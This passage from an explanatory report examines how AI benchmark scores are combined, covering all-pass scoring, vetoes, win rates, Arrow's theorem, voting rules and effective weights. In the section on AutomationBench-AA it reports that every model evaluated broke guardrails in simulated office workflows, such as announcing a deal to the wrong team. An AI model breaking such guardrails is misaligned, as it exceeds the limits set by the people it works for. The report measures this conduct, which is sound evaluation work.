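| Data envelopment analysis (each country gets its most favourable weights) | 0.56 | 10 | four-way tie |
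| Principal component analysis (weights from the pattern of the data) | 0.55 | 8 | 8 |

The minimum changed every country's rank, but none by more than two places. The two countries that moved most were ones the researchers had deliberately given uneven scores. One was worst on both environmental indicators, and its rank ranged from first to last. The other was worst on all three social indicators, and its rank ranged from joint first to last. Without the two methods that derive weights from the data, these ranges narrowed to 6th–10th and 5th–10th. Changing the weights of the arithmetic mean moved the ranking about as much as changing the rule did.

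The data are small and invented, so they illustrate mechanisms but can't show how large the effects would be on a real leaderboard. The researchers advise against interpreting differences in correlation below about 0.1. Still, the high correlations are less reassuring than they look for anyone who cares mainly about first place, because the country that led on the plain average stayed alone at the top under only eight of the 16 alternatives.

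The exercise also shows that the label "non-compensatory" can be misleading. One of the methods takes the median of a country's percentile ranks, so raising the country's top scores doesn't improve its result. But the median also ignores how bad the lowest scores are. For example, 90, 70, 60, 50, 30 and 90, 90, 60, 30, 30 both have a median of 60. The method's ranking of countries was closer to the arithmetic mean's than to the minimum's.

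### The arithmetic of all-pass scoring

AI benchmarks often apply the all-pass rule within a single task. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, contains 100 questions from professionals about long documents such as insurance policies and floor plans. Artificial Analysis counts 1,275 criteria in it, or about 13 per question, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its question. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) also reports the average share of criteria met, but it ranks models by the strict pass rate. The paper argues that an answer can be almost entirely right and still useless, such as a list of companies that includes the one a footnote disqualifies. The strict rate is meant to show what a user can count on a model to get right every time.

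If a model meets each criterion with probability p, and the criteria are independent, it passes a task with k criteria with probability pᵏ. The next table gives this probability for the GDP.pdf average of 12.75 criteria and for a rubric of 57. LawNext's *Some thoughts on Harvey's launch of LAB* (2026) describes the task with the longer rubric, a sample from the legal-software firm Harvey about a company takeover.

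| Success on each criterion | Tasks passed, 12.75 criteria | Tasks passed, 57 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 52% | 5% |
| 98% | 77% | 32% |
| 99% | 88% | 56% |

In late November 2026, the best all-pass score in Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* was 33.4%. A model whose chances of meeting each criterion were independent would get that score by meeting about 92% of them. The length of the rubric matters as much as the model's reliability. In GDP.xlsx, a related spreadsheet benchmark, rubrics have between 3 and 30 criteria. With a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, such a model would pass 86% of the tasks with the shortest rubrics and 21% of those with the longest.

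Real criteria are not independent, however, so the pass rate depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. A model that meets 95% of the criteria on tasks with 12.75 criteria each averages 0.64 failures per task. If it never fails more than one criterion on the same task, it passes 36% of the tasks. If its failures are all on 5% of the tasks, where it fails every criterion, it passes 95%. Two models with identical criterion scores can therefore be almost 60 percentage points apart under the all-pass rule.

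Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, show why results on different criteria tend to be correlated. One task is to find the codes that a medical form uses for housebound patients. One criterion requires all eight codes, and another requires the correct value for all eight. GPT-6 Astra found three codes and gave the right values for them, but it failed both criteria because it omitted the other five. Other criteria conflict, because a longer list is more likely to be complete but also more likely to include an error.

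Some criteria apply only under a condition, such as "if the response includes a tenancy, it should state the details correctly", and others only forbid a particular mistake. An empty answer satisfies nearly all of these. By the researchers' classification, it would meet 263 of the 791 criteria in GDP.xlsx (33%) without passing a single task. This is a good reason not to rely on the average share of criteria met.

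Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tests AI systems on 120 legal tasks. Its headline score combines the all-pass rule with a veto, which gives a task zero if the work contains a "material hallucination", an error that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Of the 15 leading entries, Muse Spark 1.3 meets the most criteria, 96.0%, but ranks tenth with a headline score of 8.9%. The leader, Astra for Law 6.2, meets 94.4% of criteria and has a headline score of 20.8%. The veto probably explains most of the reversal, because Muse Spark averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task and Astra for Law averages 0.03.

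Seven of the 15 entries average 0.06 or fewer such hallucinations, so the veto has little effect on them and their scores show the effect of the all-pass rule more clearly. Those scores match pᵏ with 25 to 30 independent criteria. If the private tasks' rubrics are about as long as the sample task's, which has 57 criteria, failures must cluster. That would make sense, because the 57 criteria cover only nine legal issues, and a model that overlooks an issue will probably fail several criteria.

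### Smooth progress that looks sudden

Among those seven entries, the weakest meets 90.5% of the criteria and the strongest meets 94.4%, a difference of about four percentage points. But the strongest entry's all-pass score is about two and a half times the weakest's, at 20.8% compared with 8.1%.

Researchers have disagreed about how much this kind of magnification explains sudden gains in larger models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules made much of the improvement look sudden. On an arithmetic problem, for example, a model usually gets credit only if every digit is right, so its score behaves like pᵏ. When they counted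 the wrong tokens in each answer instead, the GPT-3 models improved gradually with size. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option as the most likely.

Later work supports a more limited version of the claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tests on which models stayed at chance level until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold. The pattern remained with continuous metrics, so an all-or-nothing rule can't be the whole explanation. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice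 scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probability the model assigns to the particular wrong options.

An all-pass rule can therefore turn steady improvement into a jump, but a jump doesn't prove that the rule created it. The jump matters to a law firm that can use only flawless memos, which gains a lot when the pass rate goes from 8% to 21%. Someone forecasting the next model would do better to follow the criterion scores, which start moving earlier. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of legal tasks on which a model misses at most one or two criteria, which shows how many failures are narrow.

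### Strict rules inside an average

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index mixes several of these rules. GDP.pdf and the index's two terminal-based tests are all-pass, so a model has to pass every check in a task. FrontierCode 2.0 vetoes solutions that fail its blocking checks and gives partial credit to those that pass. All these scores then go into the index's weighted average.

AutomationBench-AA, which has a weight of 5%, shows what happens to a veto in such a structure. Its 657 tasks are office workflows in simulated business software, each with objectives to complete and guardrails to respect, such as not announcing a deal to the wrong team. A model that breaks a guardrail scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it completed. Zapier, which developed the test, uses a stricter rule. Its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* requires every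 check to pass and treats partial credit as a diagnostic. When Artificial Analysis added the test to its index in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit but completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full without a violation.

Suppose a model that would otherwise complete every objective breaks a guardrail on one task in ten. Its score on the test drops from 100% to 90%, and its index score drops by half a point. Five extra percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical work with a weight of 10%, would make up for that. Even if the model broke a guardrail on every task, it would lose only five index points. The veto removes all credit for a task, but higher scores elsewhere can offset the loss.

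Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn in general terms that a limit set at an early stage constrains the final score only if later stages don't undo it. They recommend compensatory rules within groups of close substitutes and stricter rules between groups. The Intelligence Index does roughly the opposite. Its order can be defended, because the criteria for one memo are rarely substitutes for each other, while a general index has to compare models that are good at different things. It becomes a problem when a buyer takes a high index score as a sign that a model respects guardrails.

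Moving the veto to the top of the index would not help much. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), every model it evaluated when it launched AutomationBench-AA broke guardrails, so a rule that gave zero for any violation would have given them all zero. A usable veto at that level would have to tolerate some rate of violations. A buyer who cares about guardrails can look at the test's own page, where Artificial Analysis reports the number of objectives completed per violation separately from the score.

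## Ranking models by wins and places instead of scores

Averaging requires scores on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the winner. Assessors can avoid that choice by keeping only the order of the models on each test. A model that is ahead of another on a test stays ahead whether the assessor writes the results as percentages, logarithms or z-scores, and a test doesn't count for more just because its scores are widely spread.

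*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a large benchmark suite from Stanford University, that measures accuracy differently from task to task. Some tasks count exact matches with the right answer, while translation uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The paper grants that a plain average is easy to understand, but it calls averaging different metrics "dubious semantically" and instead ranks the models by how often they beat one another.

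### Majorities, average ranks and win rates

*Pairwise majority* compares two models at a time and prefers the one that is ahead on more tests. *Average rank* takes the mean of a model's places over all tests, and the lowest mean wins. It gives the same order as the *Borda count*, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, which awards a model one point for each rival it beats on each test. The *win rate* expresses those points as a percentage. It is the share of comparisons with other models, over all tests, that a model wins. With m models, no ties and no missing scores,

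$$\text{win rate} = \frac{m - \text{average rank}}{m - 1}$$

so average ranks, Borda counts and win rates always agree on the order.

Of the three invented models, A scored 90, 70 and 40; B scored 66, 66 and 65; and C scored 50, 94 and 52. Their places are as follows.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average rank | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 2 | 50% |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | 2 | 50% |
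| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 2 | 50% |

Under pairwise majority, A beats B (on tests 1 and 2), B beats C (on tests 1 and 3) and C beats A (on tests 2 and 3), so there is a cycle and no winner. Condorcet described the same problem for voters in 1785. A buyer who compares two of the models and then compares the better one with the third will always choose the third, so the order of the comparisons decides the purchase.

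Average ranks can't produce a cycle, but here they tie all three models. Each model comes first, second and third exactly once, so any rule that uses only places and treats all tests and all models alike also produces a tie. To pick a winner, an assessor must either weight the tests unequally or go back to the scores.

Wins and places don't show how far apart the scores are. On test 2, C beats A by 24 points and A beats B by 4, but each counts as one win. Like min-max scaling, ranks can magnify noise, since five models that score between 88.0 and 88.4 are still spread across five places.

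### How a weaker model can change the winner

Suppose that five other tests put the models in the order A, B, C three times and in the order B, C, A twice.

| Measure | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, all three models | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | B |
| Win rate, all three models | 60% | 70% | 20% | B |
| Average rank without C | 1.4 | 1.6 | – | A |
| Win rate without C | 60% | 40% | – | A |

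B ranks first when C is in the table, but removing C puts A first. C loses to B on every test, so nobody choosing among the three would pick it, yet its presence determines whether A or B wins. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

This happens because average rank measures the distance between two models by how many other models fall between them. On the three tests that A wins, B is directly behind it, so A leads by one place. On the two tests that B wins, C falls between them, so B leads by two. Adding a model to the table can therefore change the distance between two others.

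A buyer who fears bad failures might reasonably choose B. B is never worse than second, while A also loses to C whenever it loses to B, so C's position hints at how badly A fails. But the raw scores show this directly, and they don't depend on which models people submit.

### What happened to HELM's win rate

Liang and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a win rate means little on its own, because it changes with the models chosen for comparison. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) analysed the HELM scores of 37 models on 16 groups of tasks. They found that the two leaders, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether a weaker model, Cohere Medium, was included.

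Perlitz and colleagues argue that such cases are to be expected. Developers often release a model in several sizes, and the largest tends to beat the smaller ones on every test, while a competing model with different strengths beats them on only some. In their example, one model scores 10 on each of three tests, and another scores 12, 12 and 8. The second has the higher average and wins two of the three tests, so its win rate is 67% and the first model's is 33%. If someone adds a weak model that scores 9 on every test, both win rates become 67%. Adding a second copy of the weak model puts the first model ahead, at 78% to 67%.

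A developer could exploit this by submitting many slightly damaged copies of its own model, each with one wrong sentence per group of tasks. Perlitz and colleagues don't expect anyone to do this on purpose, but ordinary product families can have a similar effect.

The researchers also tested how far the ranking depends on the choice of tasks by repeatedly drawing new sets from HELM's 16 groups. Neighbouring models at the top changed places in about 22% of the draws. This fell to 14% when the researchers counted each dataset separately instead of grouping them first. They concluded that discussing HELM's top model was pointless. Win rates are only partly responsible for this instability, since a different choice of tasks would also affect a ranking based on average scores. But HELM already had a score for every model on every dataset, so it didn't have to rely on comparisons, as it would have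 if it had only people's preferences between pairs of answers.

HELM later used averages as well. *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reports the mean score across seven Arabic-language benchmarks as its headline result. The best model with downloadable weights, a version of Qwen3, has a mean of 0.786, which does not change when another model is added. Averaging is probably easier to defend here than it was for a mixture of exact matches and BLEU scores, because all seven benchmarks are sets of questions or prompts in one language. The older win-rate tables remain online, but HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

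### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority handles the five-test example well. A beats B on three tests to two, with or without C. But pairwise majority can produce cycles, which average rank cannot. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule of this kind is free of such defects. His theorem is about voters and candidates, but it applies equally to tests and models. If there are at least three models and at least two tests, and the rule uses nothing except the order of the models on each test, it cannot meet all of these conditions:

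- It works for every possible combination of test results.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If one model is ahead of another on every test, it is ahead overall.
- No single test dictates the overall order regardless of the others.
- The order of two models depends only on how each test orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Each rule violates at least one condition. Pairwise majority can produce cycles, and average rank violates independence. Ranking all models by test 1 alone meets the other conditions but makes test 1 a dictator.

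The theorem shows that every rule that ignores the size of the differences between scores fails for some combination of results, but it doesn't show that such combinations are common. It doesn't cover averages of raw percentages, which meet the independence condition because each model's average depends only on its own scores. Min-max scaling makes the averages depend on other models again.

### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

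Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how serious these problems are in practice. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores, including the language benchmarks GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, and eleven that use win rates. Three of the eleven came from HELM, seven from its sister project for image generators, and one from a collection of coding tests.

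*Diversity* in their study is the degree to which tasks disagree about the order of the models. With n tasks and m models, they add up each model's places and calculate

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\,S}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' totals and the average total. If all tasks agree, the totals lie as far apart as possible and diversity is 0. Models A, B and C all have a total of 6 on the original three tests, so S is 0 and diversity is 1. The five-test example has a diversity of 0.72.

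*Sensitivity* is how much the overall ranking can move after changes that leave every task's own order of the models intact. For the win-rate benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top 20% of models among themselves and then added models from the other 80%, using an optimization algorithm to find the additions that disturbed the order most. New models can't reorder raw averages, so the score-based benchmarks needed a different disturbance. There the algorithm replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. If a share α of a task's answers stays intact, a model's expected score changes from s to

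$$s' = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)p$$

where p is the score that any model gets on the randomized part. Since p is the same for all models, the order on the task survives, but the gaps shrink by the factor α. In effect, the change reduces the task's weight.

For the three invented models, randomizing half the answers in test 1 is enough to reverse the order of their averages, from A, B, C to C, B, A, because it halves the gaps between their scores on that test.

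The researchers measured the disturbance by the share of model pairs that changed order and by the largest move by a single model, relative to the length of the ranking. For the score-based benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 on the first measure and 0.77 on the second, compared with 0.61 and 0.50 for the win-rate benchmarks. The next table gives three of the score-based results.

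| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% of the table |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% of the table |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% of the table |

The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, averaged six tasks that ranged from common sense to mathematics. Among its top 100 models, the algorithm could reverse the order of more than half of all pairs and move one model by about 85 places. Zhang and Hardt attribute the disagreement between the tasks to their variety and to the low barrier for submissions. The selection of models may also contribute, because the top 100 out of thousands have similar averages, so small changes in weight can reorder them. Agreement between tasks gives only partial protection. On GLUE, few pairs changed order, but one model could still move by almost three quarters of the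 table.

These results are worst cases, and an assessor who picks slightly different weights at random should expect much smaller changes. The algorithm could randomize 99% or more of a task's answers, which lets one task count a hundred times as much as another. Few people would call such weights equally defensible, so the results with tighter limits are more informative. When at least 10% of the answers in each task had to stay intact, the largest move on the real benchmarks was between 18% and 71% of the table. When at least half had to stay intact, so that no task could count more than twice as much as another, the algorithm still reversed 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one model by 45% of the table.

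In the win-rate results, at least one leading model could move by half the table or more on more than half of the eleven benchmarks. But the table covers only the top 20% of models, which is about five of the 26 in the image-generation benchmarks, so half of it is two places. A move of that size matters a lot to a developer who hopes to be first, but it doesn't make the ranking chaotic.

The relationship between diversity and stability follows partly from the definitions. If all tasks rank the models identically, neither new weights nor new models can change the order. In the study, real benchmarks lie roughly on a straight line between this extreme and a benchmark of random scores, and none combines high diversity with high stability. The fit includes artificial benchmarks at both ends, which probably makes the relationship look neater than it would with only the few real ones.

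Averaging avoids the particular defect in Arrow's theorem, but its rankings depend on the spread of each test's scores instead of on the list of competitors. We can't tell from the study which dependence is worse, because it disturbed the two kinds of benchmark in different ways. For a leaderboard that anyone can join, the dependence on competitors seems more troubling, because a developer can add models but usually can't control the scale of the scores.

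### When majority voting works

The first condition in Arrow's theorem, that the rule must work for every possible combination of results, is the easiest to question, because real test results follow patterns. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the patterns in HELM's data are regular enough for pairwise majority to work. They used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Within each subject, they counted each measurement, such as accuracy, running time or output length, as a vote on which of two models was better.

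Among three models tested on formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers.

| Measurement | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

On a majority of three measurements, GPT-4 ranks above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of three models and three measurements for each subject, so cycles were easy to find even if most comparisons are not cyclic.

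Average ranks were unstable in the same data. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 subjects, this changed the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, the added model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, to fifth, behind both.

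The paper's positive results concern patterns that rule out cycles, the best known of which is *single-peakedness*. Measurements are single-peaked if we can arrange the models along one line so that each measurement ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, the line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that pairwise majority then gives a consistent ranking, provided the number of voters (here, measurements) is odd. This rules out a cycle like the one between A, B and C, where every model comes last on some test, because the middle one of any three models on the line never comes last of the three.

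This can hold even when each measurement has a different winner. On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 is in the middle of the line and beats each of the other two on two of the three measurements.

Two other patterns guarantee a consistent ranking. In the first, which again requires an odd number of measurements, any group of models can be split into two parts so that every measurement ranks all of one part above all of the other. In the second, any two measurements disagree about at most one pair of models.

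Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measurements. In 40.9% of them, the results were single-peaked in all 57 subjects, and in 46.5% at least one of the three patterns held throughout. When each subject was counted separately, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same sizes.

This is encouraging, but much of the order comes from measurements that are almost the same. HELM records four kinds of accuracy that differ only in how strictly an answer must match the correct one. When only these were used as votes, the results were single-peaked throughout in 99% of the combinations. The next table shows how the share of consistent results in votes between three measurements changes when efficiency measurements (time and length) replace some of them.

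| Voters | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy measurements | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.8% | 80.8% |

Voting is most reliable when the voters nearly agree and there is little left to decide. The second row is less impressive than it looks, since two nearly identical accuracy measurements can usually outvote the third. Majority rankings also rarely form cycles by chance in small tables. With three models and three measurements, even random rankings give a consistent majority 94.4% of the time. With nine models the figure falls to 14.2%, compared with 80% in HELM's data, so the patterns matter much more on long leaderboards.

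The three patterns were rarer outside HELM. At least one of them appeared in 17 of the 63 datasets in PMLB, a collection for conventional machine-learning programs, and in only four of 80 datasets from OpenML, a similar collection. The patterns guarantee a consistent ranking, but one can also occur without them. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking on 51 of the PMLB datasets and 40 of the OpenML ones.

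For the remaining cases, Gordienko and colleagues recommend first checking whether one model beats every other, even if the models below it form a cycle. One did on a further 21 OpenML datasets. If there is no such model, the assessor reports the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This group excluded at least one model on 18 of the last 19 datasets. For models A, B and C, the group would contain all three, showing that majority voting can't choose between them.

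A consistent ranking can still change with the sample of questions. When the researchers redrew the exam questions at random and recalculated accuracy, time and length, the original winner beat every other model in 87.1% of the draws on average, and the full ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

### Other voting rules

Average rank and pairwise majority are two of many voting rules. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight for benchmarks. *Copeland's rule* takes the number of rivals a model beats by majority and subtracts the number that beat it. *Minimax* ranks models by their worst majority defeat, placing the model with the smallest one first. *Plurality* counts only first places. The *Dowdall rule* gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on.

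To compare the rules, the researchers started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one by one, and counted how often the order of the first two changed. They repeated this 50 times on each benchmark. The table gives the average number of changes per run and how many of the 30 systems on GLUE tied.

| Rule | Changes, GLUE | Changes, SuperGLUE | Tied systems, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0 | 0 | 1 |
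| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 | 0 |

Copeland's rule looks like the best compromise of the five voting rules. It leaves few ties and is much more stable than the Borda count, and therefore also more stable than the win rate. Minimax is about as stable as Copeland's rule, but it leaves most of the systems tied. That makes it of little use for a full ranking, though it may be good enough for picking a winner. In the five-test example, Copeland's rule and minimax both put A first with or without C.

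None of this establishes which ranking is right, since Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true order to check the rules against. But the choice of rule can affect conclusions that people care about. On GLUE, the human baseline ranked 15th by average score, which seemed to confirm that AI systems had overtaken people on this benchmark. Under plurality and the Dowdall rule it ranked second, because humans were still the best at several tasks. On SuperGLUE, humans came first under plurality, Dowdall and Copeland, but not under the average.

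If the scores have a shared meaning, such as the percentage of a buyer's work done correctly, an average is preferable because it preserves the margins between models, and a model's average doesn't depend on the other models. Otherwise, Copeland's rule with ties left in place is easier to defend than a win rate. An assessor who wants to keep win rates can compare every model with the same fixed set of reference models, so that later submissions can't reorder earlier ones. The ranking still depends on the choice of reference models. In the five-test example, using only C as the reference would give B a win rate of 100% and A a win rate of 60%, although A beats B on most tests.

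Using ranks does not settle how much each test should count. In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues compared seven language models on performance, efficiency and fairness. DeBERTa had the best average performance, but an unweighted Borda count favoured smaller models that need less computing power. Efficiency counted four times for every task because the researchers had recorded four measurements of it, including running time and carbon footprint.

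## Setting weights when tests overlap, repeat or are missing

Nobody decided that efficiency should have so much influence in that comparison of language models. Something similar happens in most composites, because a test's influence depends not only on the weight the assessor gives it but also on how widely its scores are spread, how much it overlaps with other tests, and which models have a score for it.

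Small changes to the published weights can change which model ranks first, and few assessors could explain why a test should have a weight of 33% rather than 36%. In the invented table, model A leads B by one point when the tests have equal weights of 33.3%. If the assessor raises test 3 to 36% and gives the other two tests 32% each, B leads with 65.64 points to A's 65.60. B overtakes A when test 3's weight reaches 35.9%. Raising test 2 to 37% instead would put C first.

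### Nominal and effective weights

The *effective weight* of a test is the influence it actually has on the composite. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the idea to the psychologists Stanley and Wang, who introduced it in 1968. If the composite y is the sum of the component scores xᵢ multiplied by their nominal weights wᵢ, the effective weight of component i is

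$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{w_i \cdot \text{cov}(x_i, y)}{\text{var}(y)}$$

The covariance measures how much the test's scores rise and fall with the composite, and the variance measures how spread out the composite is. The effective weights always add up to 100%.

The tests in the invented table have equal nominal weights, but with the weak model D included, their effective weights are 11%, 82% and 7%. Test 2 accounts for most of the differences between the four averages because D scored zero on it.

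Overlap has a similar effect, even when all scores have the same spread. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who rates her staff on publications, teaching and administration. She standardizes each score to a variance of 1 and gives all three equal weights. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are uncorrelated with both. The variance of the sum is then 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4. Publications contribute 1 to this and the other two contribute 1.7 each, so the effective weights are about 23%, 39% and 39%. A researcher could reasonably complain that publications count too little.

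Effective weights do not always make sense as shares. If D is left out of the invented table, the three tests have effective weights of 954%, −431% and −423%, which still add up to 100%. This happens because the models' strengths and weaknesses almost cancel out, leaving their averages only 1.3 points apart. Paruolo and colleagues therefore prefer the *main effect*, the average share of the composite's variance that would disappear if one component were the same for everybody. The main effect is never negative, but the main effects of overlapping components can add up to more than 100%.

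"Ratings and rankings: voodoo or science?" calculated main effects for six published indices and found that they hardly ever matched the nominal weights. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, recruiters' opinions had a weight of 10% but a main effect of 54%, while the ratio of teachers to students had a weight and a main effect of 20%. In most cases, adjusting the weights could not have solved the problem, because the components were correlated in such a way that no set of non-negative weights would have produced the importance the developers had announced.

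A mismatch between the two kinds of weight is not always an error. Equal weights are right for a buyer whose work is split equally among three kinds of task, however widely the scores on each test are spread. But it is wrong to tell readers that the three tests influence the ranking equally.

With other combining rules, the effective weight can differ from model to model. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that process images and text, combines seven scores with a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Each score has a nominal weight of one seventh. The researchers define its effective weight by how strongly a small change in it moves the composite:

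$$w_a = \frac{1/s_a^2}{\sum_b 1/s_b^2}$$

For a model with one score of 0.4 and six of 0.8, the weak score has an effective weight of 40% and each of the others has 10%. The researchers designed it this way to penalize bottlenecks.

A shorter test adds more noise to a composite than a longer one with the same weight, because a percentage based on fewer questions is noisier. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines ten variants of a small Qwen model on a composite of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K has only about a tenth as many questions as MMLU but is the main source of the composite's variance, probably in part because it is shorter.

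### Tests that count twice

Suppose one of the three tests in the example appears in the suite twice, perhaps under a different name. If all four entries have equal weight, the averages are as follows.

| Test listed twice | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 65.7 | 65.3 | A |
| Test 1 | 72.5 | 65.8 | 61.5 | A |
| Test 2 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 72.5 | C |
| Test 3 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 62.0 | B |

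Whoever chooses the duplicate chooses the winner.

Two tests are rarely identical, but it is not unusual for them to share questions. The OpenVLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that process images, averages eight benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) points out that one of them, MMStar, took 345 of its 1,500 questions from another, MathVista. For example, a question about a timetable appears in both with the same four options, so it counts twice.

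Some published methods openly allow double counting. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, groups benchmarks by the type of financial work they are relevant to and acknowledges that a benchmark such as MMLU can appear under three types and influence all three scores.

The choice of weights can change scores while leaving the ranking nearly the same. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how models use tools in long financial tasks, averages nine measurements. A language model judges six of them and an algorithm calculates three, so the judged measurements have two thirds of the weight because there are more of them. When the researchers gave each group half the weight, the overall score of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.788 to 0.826. The other models' scores shifted too, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.974 with the old one.

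*BenchScope* (2026) describes a more fragile ranking, a leaderboard of 4,576 models scored on six benchmarks. Two of the six, the reasoning test BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, provide largely the same information. When the researchers recalculated the ranking to reduce this overlap, the overall order changed little, but the leader dropped to fourth. When they kept only three benchmarks, chosen to be as independent as possible, five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. This second result also reflects the loss of half the tests, so it doesn't isolate the effect of double counting. The researchers conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects this ranking more than their weights do.

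### Sharing weight among similar tests

An assessor who deletes one of two similar tests avoids double counting but also loses evidence, since a second set of questions reduces the role of luck. The alternative is to keep both tests and let them share their weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, worked out what rules for this should look like. The assessor first chooses a measure of distance between tests, under which near-duplicates, or *clones*, are close together. A function then turns the distances into weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer want it to meet these conditions:

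- Every test has a positive weight.
- Tests in symmetrical positions have equal weights.
- Nearly identical tests have nearly equal weights.
- Slightly altering the tests alters their weights only slightly.
- Adding a clone affects only the weights of tests close to it.

Requiring a group of clones to keep exactly the weight that a single test would have had conflicts with the other conditions. For example, an assessment might have a coding test and, far away from it, three nearly identical translation tests. Coding and translation would each get half the weight. If the three translation tests are equally far apart, each should get 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should count as one, which gives the third test 1/4 and each of the close pair 1/8. All three are almost identical in both cases, so a tiny change in the distances would cause a large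 change in the weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore require clones to share only some of their weight. They show how to construct suitable functions for ordinary Euclidean distances, but they leave the assessor to choose the distance, which determines which tests count as similar.

Lin and Lin use a simpler function. A language model converts the description of each benchmark into a point in space, and the similarity k between two benchmarks falls from 1 for identical descriptions towards 0 for distant ones. The weight of benchmark i is proportional to

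$$u_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k_{ij}}$$

where the sum includes the benchmark itself. Suppose that test 3 of the example appears twice and that the other two tests are unrelated to it and to each other. The two copies get 1/2 each and the other tests get 1, so test 3 again has a third of the total weight and A wins. If someone rewrites the description of the copy so that the similarity drops to 0.5, each version gets 2/3, and together they have 40% of the weight. That is less than the 50% they would have with equal weights, but still enough for B to win.

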